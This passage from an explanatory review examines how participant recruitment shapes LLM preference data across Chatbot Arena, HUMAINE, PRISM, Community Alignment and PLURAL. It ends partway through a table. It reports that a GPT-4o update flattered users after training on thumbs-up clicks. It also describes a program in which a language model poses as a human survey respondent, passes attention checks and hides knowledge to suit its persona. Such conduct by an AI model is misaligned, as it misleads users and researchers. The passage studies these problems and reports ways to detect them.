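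Harder questions could explain some of the rise. The log has no prompt text, so the researchers could only check this using labels for features such as difficulty and language. Among short, easy prompts in English, the monthly rise was 1.3 points instead of 1.7, so harder questions probably don't explain most of it.

Choices between two answers were much more stable. In 2024, visitors who picked a winner chose the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. Researchers can therefore combine these choices across months more safely than verdicts on whether an answer is good enough. A training target built from "both are bad" votes would mix the standards of different periods.

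### Votes as a target for developers

Developers can get Arena's votes in several ways. Chiang and colleagues promised to release more than 100,000 votes, and developers can train a reward model on votes paired with the two answers being compared. The site still publishes only part of its data, according to the leaderboard policy of LMArena (2025). Singh and colleagues report that developers who run their own models for the site see every prompt those models receive, while developers whose models run elsewhere can request 20% of the data involving their models, including the votes.

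A developer can also submit several private versions of a model and release the one that does best. This shapes the product around visitors' preferences without training a reward model. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google on the main site in the period before Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. They argue that publishing only the best result inflates a company's score.

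Arena's operators replied that their testing policy has been public since March 2024 and lets any developer submit as many versions as the site has room for. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on developers' cooperation.

They also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice. In one passage they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures can't both come from the same simulation, because testing more versions should never lower the expected best score. Arena objects that the gain depends on how much the simulated versions differ, which Singh and colleagues chose, and puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

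The disagreement is easier to follow after separating luck from real differences:

- Suppose that a company submits 50 identical copies of a model and each gets 3,000 votes. Random variation alone would give the best copy a score about 14 points too high on average, or a little less if some votes are ties. Fresh votes after release would remove this advantage, as Arena says.
- Suppose instead that the versions differ, and that one uses a chattier style that Arena's visitors enjoy. Its advantage would persist however many votes the site collected.

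Singh and colleagues tried both on a small scale. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error, although four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, but their margins of error overlap slightly. These tests show that small differences in rank mean little, but they don't establish how much a company would gain from testing 27 versions.

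Arena considers any lasting gain a real improvement. The Decoder quotes its operators as saying that it is good if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". This is reasonable to the extent that Arena's visitors resemble the people who will use the model. If they don't, the company has found the version those visitors like best, and other users may like it less.

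The press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes a possible example. One of Meta's Llama 4 models reached second place on Arena, which puzzled users who didn't find it that good. The mismatch may have arisen because the version on Arena had been "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one Meta had released.

The critics also object that the largest companies receive most of the data. They estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of it and OpenAI's 20.4%. Arena replies that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also disputes a figure of 8.8% for open models and gives 40.9% instead. Most of this gap comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues estimate 8.9% for models with fully open code and data, and another 29.7% for models whose developers release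 only the trained network. The total of 38.6% is close to Arena's figure.

To test how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model to imitate example answers. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of comparisons, respectively, with a Llama model on 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The two copies trained on Arena data scored slightly lower on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (64.4% and 65.9%) than the copy trained without it (66.5%), which the researchers take as a sign that the gains are specific to Arena.

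The experiment is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears. Arena points out that a language model, not visitors, judged the 500 prompts. A multiple-choice test also can't show whether the copies became better at conversation in general. A better check would have used prompts from people who had never visited Arena. Singh and colleagues have firmer evidence that old prompts help predict new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

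Arena promised some changes after the criticism, including clearer notices when it retires a model. It also said that if a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It did not accept the main recommendation, to publish every version's score. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that the operators' first public responses didn't address the practice of selecting the best score.

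### Dishonest votes

A site open to anyone is also open to people who want a particular model to win. They may recognise the model by its style or get it to name its maker, then vote for it regardless of how good its answer is. The operators filter out conversations that mention model or company names, which removes the simplest clues.

Chiang and colleagues also tested a way to detect unusual voters. It compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, and flags the visitor if the votes are too unlikely as a group. They tried it on 25 ordinary visitors and 25 chosen by hand for behaviour such as typing "hi" a hundred times. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged one ordinary visitor and only 13 of the unusual ones, even though their behaviour was fairly conspicuous. A person who asked sensible questions and favoured one strong model would look much like an honest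 visitor.

Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, which found that removing a handful of votes can change which model ranks first.

### Thumbs-up data and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

Companies also collect feedback inside their own products. ChatGPT users, for example, can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings also come only from people who choose to give them, but they aren't preference labels, because the user rates one answer instead of comparing two.

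In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, after adding these clicks to the training rewards. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account, in which user feedback was one of several causes. The update had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the user feedback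 had "likely" amplified the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI did not estimate how much the feedback contributed, and it described no test that removed the feedback but kept the other changes.

OpenAI's account gives some reason to doubt that the main problem was an unusual fondness for flattery among the users who clicked. Before the release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at how much they used it, their clicks, and their choices between pairs of answers. These users seemed to like it. A few of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good.

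ChatGPT's users gave this feedback, so the sample resembled the people the product served more closely than a team of contractors would. This didn't prevent the failure, because a user who has just read a flattering answer can report that it was pleasant but may not yet know whether it was good advice. Recruiting different people would do little to solve this problem. Researchers would also need to ask for judgements later, or after a longer conversation. Arena's votes have a similar weakness, since the average conversation in its early data lasted only 1.3 turns (a turn is one message and its reply).

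### HUMAINE's paid participants

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) designed HUMAINE to have longer conversations and a known group of participants. They work for Prolific, which supplies paid participants for online studies, and recruited all 23,404 people through its platform.

HUMAINE used 22 groups, each defined by country and one other characteristic. The American groups covered three age bands, four ethnic groups and three political affiliations. The British groups covered the same age bands, four ethnic groups and supporters of five parties. One person could belong to several groups. A Hispanic Democrat aged 25, for example, qualified for three and could take part once for each. The researchers aimed for groups of similar size, and each had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons.

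Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to exchange at least three messages with the models before they could judge them, and the median conversation had six turns. They then chose a winner or a tie on five questions, one about the conversation as a whole and four about particular qualities, such as reasoning and communication style. The whole task took about 15 minutes, and the pay was £9 an hour. A language model watched for careless messages, and the researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the participants. (A later section covers participants on paid panels who let a machine write their answers.)

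The dataset has 119,890 judgements. If each comparison produced five of them, there was about one comparison per participant, so a few enthusiasts could not have dominated the dataset the way they can on a site that lets people vote as often as they like.

Petrova and colleagues then fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry model that takes account of who is answering. Each language model has an overall skill, plus adjustments for each age band, ethnic group and political affiliation. For a given participant, model A's advantage over model B, written *η*, is the difference in their skills plus the difference in the adjustments that apply to that person. The probabilities of each answer are:

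$$P(A) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{Z}, \quad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{Z}, \quad P(B) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{Z}, \quad Z = e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu$$

The number *ν* controls how common ties are. Suppose *ν* is 0.25 and A's overall skill is 0.3 higher than B's. If the adjustments for people under 35 add 0.3 to A's advantage, *η* is 0.6, and a participant in that group will choose A about 70% of the time and B 21%. If the adjustments for people over 55 subtract 0.5, *η* is −0.2, and a participant in that group will choose A 36% of the time and B 53%. A single shared score would predict that both groups prefer A.

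To produce an overall ranking, the researchers used post-stratification, weighting each group's adjustment by its share of the two countries' populations. They describe these weights as census data, but neither country's census asks about party support, so the political weights must have another source. They weighted each characteristic separately and assumed that the effects add up, so that being over 55, for example, has the same effect on a Conservative as on a Green. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using how often different people chose a tie. It held fairly well for age and politics in the United States, but less well in Britain. Some combinations were too rare to study closely, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, who supplied 26 observations.

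### How the ranking changes with age

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the 28 language models, with an estimated 95.6% chance of being the best overall. (Developers have released many stronger models since, so the ranking is out of date.) The researchers then measured how far each model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank, and averaged the differences.

| Characteristic | Average shift in rank |
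|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Two unrelated rankings of 28 models would differ by about nine places on average, so the age groups' rankings still had much in common. Some of the shifts must be due to chance, because many lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores and a few votes could reorder them. But the age groups were at least as large as the other groups, so chance should not have affected them more. The difference between age and the other two characteristics is therefore probably real.

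The top of the ranking also differed by age. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it fell from second to tenth. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants, ranking first among them in both countries. Older participants also called the overall comparison a tie slightly more often, at 12.5% against 9.7% for the youngest group.

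This finding matters for projects such as OpenAssistant and InstructGPT, because most participants who answered their surveys were young. It is a reason to test the resulting assistants with older people before assuming the assistants suit everyone. HUMAINE doesn't show that older people would dislike these assistants, since it compared finished models and trained no reward model.

HUMAINE's results don't show why the age groups differed. Younger and older people may like different styles of answer, or they may ask about different things. Participants chose their own topics, and the statistical model has no term for topic. If older people asked more medical questions and Magistral answered those badly, it would fall in their ranking even if everyone had the same taste in answers. Petrova and colleagues had a language model classify each conversation by subject, so comparing age groups within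 a single subject would help separate these explanations.

The sample has limits that quotas don't remove. Everyone in it had joined Prolific and then chosen this task, and people over 55 who do paid studies online may be more comfortable with computers than most people their age. The true difference between age groups could therefore be larger than the measured one. The researchers set no quotas for sex or education, and they recruited from only two countries, both rich and mostly English-speaking. Their employer also benefits if developers come to distrust open voting and pay for recruited participants instead. The researchers released the data, which reduces this concern because others can repeat the analysis.

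### Recruitment and task

Petrova and colleagues criticise Arena's sampling, but they compare their ranking with that of HELM, a collection of automated tests, rather than with Arena's. Gemini 2.5 Pro came only 13th on HELM. This suggests that people value things the tests don't measure, but it doesn't show whether Arena's visitors would have ranked the models differently from HUMAINE's participants.

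Even a comparison of the Arena and HUMAINE rankings on the same 28 models would be hard to interpret, because the projects recruit participants differently and give them different tasks.

| | Arena | HUMAINE |
|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Anyone who visited the site | Prolific members in 22 American and British groups |
| What they received | Free use of language models | £9 an hour |
| What the public data or paper reveals about them | Scrambled network address, language of the prompt | Country, age, ethnicity, political affiliation |
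| Length of conversation | No minimum; 1.3 turns on average in early data | At least 3 turns; median of 6 |
| Judgement | One vote | Overall winner and four particular qualities |

The first three rows concern recruitment and the last two the task. A model might rank higher on Arena than on HUMAINE because Arena's visitors are mostly enthusiasts, or because the model makes a good first impression but becomes tedious by the sixth turn. The choice of topic depends partly on both recruitment and the task. Neither project told people what to discuss, but an Arena visitor may arrive with a programming problem to solve, while a paid participant has to think of something to talk about. In HUMAINE, the most common subjects were health and sport, and only 2.4% of conversations were requests for technical assistance.

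Researchers could separate the two by giving Prolific participants Arena's task, with no minimum length and a single vote, or by asking some of Arena's visitors to complete HUMAINE's. They can't simply reweight Arena's existing votes to match a population, since the public log doesn't record voters' ages. (A later section explains why collecting millions more votes from the same kind of visitor would not help either.)

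Comparisons within HUMAINE avoid part of this problem because every age group used the same website, followed the same rules and judged the same 28 models. The assigned task therefore can't explain the differences between age groups, although the topics participants chose might. If the researchers had recruited only Americans under 35, they would have named Magistral Medium the best model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Recruiting through a campus poster or a programmers' forum might produce nearly that sample.

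## PRISM and Community Alignment: preference data from samples matched to a population

HUMAINE set quotas for its participants in only two countries and was meant to rank finished models. Three other projects produced data that developers can train on, and each tried to base its data on people who resemble a wider public. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) linked the ratings of crowdworkers from around the world to a detailed survey of each person. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that even a well-matched sample helps little if the answers people compare are too alike, and introduced a dataset called Community Alignment to avoid this problem. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) had language models write preference labels from the answers to an existing international survey instead of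 recruiting people to give them.

### Who took part in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults through Prolific in late 2023 and paid them £9 an hour for a task of about 70 minutes. The participants were born in 75 countries but lived in only 38.

Prolific could supply samples of at least 300 people for Britain and the United States, matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. These samples were still somewhat skewed, and Kirk and colleagues could correct only part of the skew. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the two balanced samples combined. In other countries, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate studies, one per country, and set quotas to keep Europeans, who are plentiful on Prolific, from taking most of the places. They balanced men and women where they could.

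A match on three characteristics doesn't guarantee a match on any others. The American sample could contain the right number of women over 55 but too many graduates among them, and the design didn't control for income or politics. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM as a whole leans towards White, Western and educated people. According to Agarwal and colleagues, more than 65% of participants were White and more than 40% came from the United States or Britain. They count nine people each from India and Japan, one each from Brazil and Malaysia, and none from Zimbabwe. Only English speakers who had joined Prolific could take part.

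### A survey linked to each rating

Participants first described their background, their values and how they would like a language model to behave. They largely agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether a model should reflect their own values, with widely spread ratings that averaged 54.

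Of the 1,500 participants, 1,396 talked to the models. The researchers asked each of them for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to the participant, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each turn. The researchers collected 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

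Researchers can turn these ratings into preference labels. If someone rates one answer 80 and another 60, the first is labelled as preferred. The ratings also record how strongly the person felt, although one participant's 80 may mean the same as another's 65. A code links each rating to the participant's survey, so researchers can compare groups in ways they cannot with Arena's public log.

### How topics and rankings differed between groups

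To find out whether different people raise different subjects, Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening messages by meaning, which sorted 70% of them into 22 topics. For each topic, the researchers estimated how a participant's gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of raising it, while holding the type of conversation fixed. About 11% of these effects were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from any other region.

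The groups still had a lot in common. In one cluster of nearly identical messages asking whether God exists, seven participants were religious and seven were not. People who had asked the same question also rated the answers differently, so the choice of topic can't explain all disagreement between people. This is relevant to HUMAINE's unexplained age differences, though it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is related to age.

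The researchers ranked the models using 6,669 opening messages from 1,246 people, chosen so that each person had contributed equally to the three types of conversation. Their scoring method can be pictured as a token moving between models. At each step, a second model is chosen at random, and the token moves to it with a probability equal to the share of comparisons it wins against the current model. A model's score is the share of time the token spends on it in the long run. If A beats B in 60% of comparisons and C in 80%, and B beats C in 70%, the token spends about 52% of its time on A, 34% on B and 14% on C.

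The ranking depended on whose ratings were included. Google's PaLM 2 came second overall but sixth among Americans. A small model from Mistral rose from 14th overall to 7th among participants from Africa, and one of Meta's Llama 2 models fell from 7th to 14th among those from Asia. The ranking also depended on subject matter. The open model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and worse in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

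Some of the regional differences are probably noise. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 people and found that the scores of the top ten models varied considerably between draws. Their regional comparison divides 1,246 people into seven groups, or fewer than 180 each on average, so a model's rank could differ by several places between regions without any real difference in taste.

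The researchers also applied their scoring method to votes from Chatbot Arena. OpenAI's GPT models ranked much lower in PRISM than on Arena, and Zephyr ranked much higher. The scoring method was the same for both, so it doesn't explain the difference, but several other things could. PRISM had different participants from Arena, steered them towards controversial topics, and told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. A model that refuses to discuss abortion loses more in PRISM than on Arena, where people bring programming problems. Refusals did lower ratings, but refusals, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation.

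### When some people choose for everyone

PRISM tests recruitment most directly by simulating a small group picking a model that everybody must use. From the matched sample for each country, Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 10, 20, 50 or 100 people at random and found the model they rated highest on average. They then measured how satisfied the whole sample would be with that model, using its average rating and how often people put its answer first when they saw one. They repeated this with 100 men, 100 White people and 100 people aged 45 or over, and separately measured the satisfaction of people outside each of those groups.

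PRISM judged one way of sampling better than another if, for every level of satisfaction, it gave people at least as good a chance of reaching that level. By this standard, larger random samples did better than smaller ones, which more often led to the choice of a poor model. In the American data, 100 men made worse choices for the full set of participants than 100 people drawn from that full set. Sampling from a single group also tended to lower the satisfaction of people outside it.

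A less expected result in the American data was that 100 White people appeared to choose slightly better for the sample as a whole than 100 people drawn from everyone, but participants who were not White ended up worse off. An average can hide this. Suppose 80 of 100 people are White, and they rate model X at 72 and model Y at 70, while the other 20 rate X at 60 and Y at 66. X has the higher average, 69.6 against 69.2, but choosing it leaves the minority with a model they rate six points lower so that the majority can have one they rate two points higher. This doesn't explain why a White-only sample would beat a mixed one on the overall average, which the mixed sample should estimate best. If White participants agreed more with each other, 100 of them might identify the majority's favourite more reliably.

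No choice of sample satisfied everyone. In the American data, people picked even the most popular model only 45% of the time when its answer was one of four, compared with 25% if they had picked at random.

The experiment may exaggerate the advantage of larger samples, because the people who chose the model were also among those whose satisfaction the researchers measured. If each country's balanced sample had about 237 people, a draw of 100 would include roughly two-fifths of them. The experiment also only selects among 21 finished models. Training on the labels could in principle produce a model that suits more people than any of the 21, or one that follows the sampled group's tastes even more closely.

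### Representative people, similar answers

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, began with a survey, for which the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples matched each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and also on race in the United States.

Each of the 15,000 participants saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as how to overcome stage fright, and picked one of four answers to each. The researchers had selected three of the answers by hand, two to express opposing values and one to balance them. The fourth was the ordinary answer of Meta's Llama 3.3.

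Most of the contrasts came from two scales used to compare societies. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasize economic and physical security, to values that emphasize diversity and self-expression. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. People within every country were spread widely across both scales. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, almost all the models' average scores fell at the secular and self-expressive ends, in a range that included only 41% of the human scores.

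The 41% comes from the main analysis, which leaves out every case in which someone picked Llama's ordinary answer, so it doesn't measure the share of people whom current models satisfy. Americans picked the ordinary answer 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude these choices, because the ordinary answer usually leaned the same way as one of the hand-picked ones and gave that side two chances to win. But the choices also suggest that many people, at least in the United States, are content with the sort of answer models already give. When the researchers put these choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, though a substantial share of people in each country still leaned towards survival values.

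The similarity of the models' answers matters for recruitment because a comparison can reveal only a preference about something that differs between the answers. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. Suppose a participant's score for an answer is *q* + *wf*, where *q* is its general quality, *f* is 1 if it draws on faith and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is how much the participant wants that. The difference that enters the Bradley–Terry formula is then:

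$$r(A) - r(B) = (q_A - q_B) + w(f_A - f_B)$$

If both answers are secular, the last term is zero and *w* disappears. Suppose a perfectly representative sample of 100 people includes 40 with a *w* of 2 and 60 with a *w* of −2. When they compare two equally good secular answers, both groups split evenly, so their labels look the same. When they compare a religious answer with a secular one, the 40 choose the religious answer about 88% of the time and the 60 choose it about 12% of the time. No number of additional labels on pairs of secular answers would reveal this difference.

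### Making the answers differ on purpose

Developers usually get several answers by running a model several times independently, with some randomness in its choice of words. If a model gives a religious reply to the message about loss 4% of the time, four runs will include at least one such reply only about 15% of the time (1 − 0.96⁴). Raising the chance to 60% would take 23 runs, which is more replies than any participant would want to read.

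Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model to write all four answers together and tell it that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because once one answer takes a certain approach, the others become less likely to take it. For the message about loss, a model might offer one reply about faith, one about giving grief time, one about seeking support from family and one about practical arrangements. A participant's choice among them is then some evidence of that participant's values.

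Averaged across models, 15% of sets of four independent answers to the survey's 60 requests included a traditional answer, and 30% included a survival-oriented one. When the four answers were written together, these figures rose to 60% and 53%. A participant who judged 20 sets would therefore see a traditional answer in about 12 of them instead of 3.

The researchers also tested whether the change helps training. They paired opening messages from PRISM with three kinds of answers: four independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, or four answers that the Llama model wrote together. A version of GPT-4o then picked the answer that best expressed a given value, and the researchers trained models on its choices. The table shows how often a small Llama model, trained with one of the four methods they tried, expressed the value more strongly than before training.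 A figure of 50% means no change.

| Value that the labels favoured | Independent answers, one model | PRISM's original answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that standard methods cannot learn these values from PRISM's answers. Their figures support a weaker claim, because training on those answers did produce some movement, particularly on the second scale. But answers written together worked much better for all four values, and adding more models was a poor substitute. Even with these answers, the small model did not move towards survival values when the researchers showed it ten examples instead of training it.

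GPT-4o produced every label in this test. This is a strength here, because it applied the same value to all three sets of answers, so only the answers differed. But without labels from PRISM's participants, the test does not measure how much they disagreed with one another.

### Who labelled Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues then used the new method to collect Community Alignment. Its 233,319 comparisons came from people who were not among the 15,000 survey participants.

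| | Survey | Community Alignment dataset |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15,000 | 3,603 |
| Recruited by | YouGov | A data-labelling vendor |
| Match with the population | Age, gender, education and region; race in the US | Missed its targets; 2,215 people form subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity |
| Language of the answers | Local language; Hindi or English in India | The same, but with instructions in English |
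| Requests | 60 prepared in advance | Some prepared in advance, others written by participants |

The vendor paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education, and collected the labels in two periods in 2025. The researchers asked for participants who matched each country's users of generative AI on age, gender and education. For ethnicity, they based the targets on the best available national figures. They say the final group differed considerably from these targets.

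Recruitment was also more selective than the survey's. The vendor required some English because participants had to read instructions and explain their choices in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may not represent places where people speak no English, which is a serious limit in Brazil and India. Everyone completed ten training tasks, including attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the request. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks like these. The checks didn't directly penalise unusual tastes, since the instructions told participants to rely on their own opinions and ignore what the company might want.

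The median participant in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prepared requests, and the data records who made each judgment. Few earlier public datasets had this combination, which helps researchers tell differences of taste from mistakes. However, the prepared requests avoid politics and health. Disagreements about those subjects can appear only where participants raised them in their own messages, and few other people will have judged the same answers.

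Deliberate contrast may have its own drawback. Labels on four very different answers show which values people favour, but not how strongly. Someone might prefer the religious condolence only slightly and be perfectly happy with the secular one. Zhang and colleagues kept Llama's ordinary answer as one of the four in the opening turn of each conversation, so researchers can at least check how often people chose a different one.

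### PLURAL: survey answers as preference labels

Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which combines two long-running studies of what people around the world believe, so they weren't limited to places where a labelling vendor has workers. Between 2017 and 2022, interviewers spoke to 156,658 people in nationally representative samples from 92 countries and territories. The interviews were mostly face to face and in widely spoken local languages, so people without a computer could take part.

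The released version of PLURAL covers 20 of these countries, with 100 respondents from each. Agarwal and colleagues chose respondents to match the national mix of sex, age and education. They kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to live and dropped those about facts or personal habits. For each respondent and question group, a language model received the person's answers and background and wrote five imaginary requests for advice, each with a preferred reply and a rejected one. A further step expanded the replies to the length of a normal chatbot answer. Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000 examples, although five requests for each of 2,000 people and 41 question groups would give 410,000.

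In one example, a factory worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike after two accidents in a month, and the preferred reply advises against it. The survey respondent never saw this question, and the label is a language model's guess about what they would say. The respondent may have disapproved of unofficial strikes in general, but might make an exception for a factory where people are getting hurt.

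Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 examples by hand and found that 98% agreed with the respondent's survey answers. They also tested whether a simple program could tell which of five countries a respondent came from. It was right 89% of the time using the original answers and 78% using the generated examples, compared with 20% for guessing, so the examples kept most of the differences between countries. Both checks compare the examples only with the survey, so they can't establish that respondents would have chosen the preferred replies.

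Zhang and colleagues' survey gives a reason to doubt that differences in stated values between countries always predict differences in which answers people prefer. Its scales of traditional and survival values come from the World Values Survey, one of PLURAL's two sources, where they clearly separate countries. When people in five countries chose between answers to everyday requests, the scales explained differences within countries but not between them. Stated values may guide people more in moral dilemmas, which make up PLURAL's examples, than in a request for a wedding toast. A developer who trained on PLURAL and then deployed the model for ordinary tasks would be relying on a connection between countries' values and their preferences that the best direct evidence does not support.

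The generated labels also leave out most of what participants usually judge. Both replies in a PLURAL example are fluent and equally confident, so a dislike of long answers, invented facts or a patronising tone cannot affect the result. Agarwal and colleagues used only English examples so that differences in language would not obscure differences in values.

Training on PLURAL moved models in the intended direction. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small Llama model separately for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, and compared its answers with each country's scores in GLOBE, an older study of cultural values among managers. The gap shrank by between 16% (Japan) and 28% (India). Examples based on invented Indian characters instead of survey respondents reduced it by 7%, compared with 18% for the same number of PLURAL examples, so the real answers helped. But the five models still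 differed from each other much less than the countries did, with only about 18% of the spread between the national profiles. A different training method raised this to 30%, which suggests that the first method lost some of the differences in the data.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that records of individual respondents, like PLURAL's, let researchers test whether a model that matches a country's average also works for groups within it. But PLURAL has only 100 people per country, so a minority that makes up 5% of the population would have about five respondents.

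People compared real outputs only to test the trained models. Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 Prolific members in India, Brazil and Japan which of two answers was more typical of their country's values. They had to leave out Malaysia and Zimbabwe, where Prolific had too few members. Evaluators chose the PLURAL model over the original about 72% of the time in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, though the result in Brazil could have been due to chance. Evaluators in India also preferred it to a model trained on Community Alignment, by 62% to 38%, although that model had learned from three times as many examples. Those in Brazil chose the two about equally often. The comparison favoured PLURAL to some extent, because Community Alignment's participants had stated their own preferences rather than their country's.

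The Indian and Brazilian evaluators were mostly men under 30, so Agarwal and colleagues asked about the country's values instead of relying on personal taste. They also asked which answer better matched the evaluator's own values, which is much closer to an ordinary preference label, but they report only the results about national values. One Japanese evaluator said that Japan prizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A model trained towards the Japanese average could suit that person less well than the model it replaced.

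## How recruitment affects the reliability of labels

Labels can look alike in the data even when participants arrived at them in different ways. Suppose participants are asked to choose the more helpful of two replies to a tenant who wants to know whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the heating. One participant clicks on the left-hand reply without reading either. Another takes "helpful" to mean sympathetic, although the researchers meant accurate. A third reads both replies carefully but has no real preference, and might well choose the other one tomorrow. A fourth asks a chatbot and clicks on the reply it recommends.

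Recruitment most affects careless clicking and machine-generated answers, because both depend on what participants want from the study and how well the platform vets them. It also affects misunderstanding somewhat, since researchers can ask for people who speak the language well, but clearer instructions help too. In Uni-RLHF's driving test, workers agreed with experts more often after seeing worked examples. When participants have no settled preference, the cause is mainly the question. Recruitment can still help with some questions, since a housing lawyer would have a firm view about the tenant, but researchers can't recruit people with firm views about which of two polite greetings is better.

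### From careless people to language models

Research on online data quality used to be mostly about inattention. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* compared Mechanical Turk, Prolific, two other commercial sources of participants, and SONA, a system through which universities recruit students. The study used five attention checks, which required participants to recall a colour mentioned in the consent form, leave a text box empty, tick "strongly agree" when told to, avoid claiming a kind of colour blindness that doesn't exist, and multiply 3 by 4.

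Apparent bots often turned out to be people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes a global trade in survey-taking, in which people buy and sell Mechanical Turk worker identities on Facebook. He found that the apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little or no English and wanted the money. Such participants may misunderstand the question and not care much, but a platform can keep many of them out by checking identity and language.

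Those older comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because a language model can pass all five checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) presents a program that takes surveys by itself. One part reads the web page and operates the controls. The other, a language model, is given an invented identity (age, income, education and so on) and chooses answers consistent with that identity and its earlier answers. The program pauses as if reading and types one key at a time, making and correcting mistakes.

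The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also hid some of its knowledge when it played someone who had not finished high school, identifying 30% of American state capitals, compared with 95.5% when it played someone with a postgraduate degree.

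This experiment shows what a determined person could do, but it doesn't measure how many people do it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood tested only whether a program could finish a survey once it had the link. They say the hardest step is building and keeping a credible account, because platforms such as Prolific keep long records of each member's behaviour and devices. They also distinguish such programs from people who ask a chatbot for help with an answer. These are fair points, although one of the five researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply.

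### How common machine answers are

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, measured the problem on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents, which showed that some of the tests were useless. People often failed some of them, and the agents hardly ever failed others. Five tests separated the two groups well:

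- a record of typing, which flags text that arrives too fast, too evenly or by suspicious pasting
- a question that machines answer too well, because few people could answer it
- two tests with instructions in transparent text, which a machine reads and a person doesn't see
- Google's reCAPTCHA, which scores how human a visitor's behaviour looks

| Source of participants | People | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five tests |
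|---|---|---|---|
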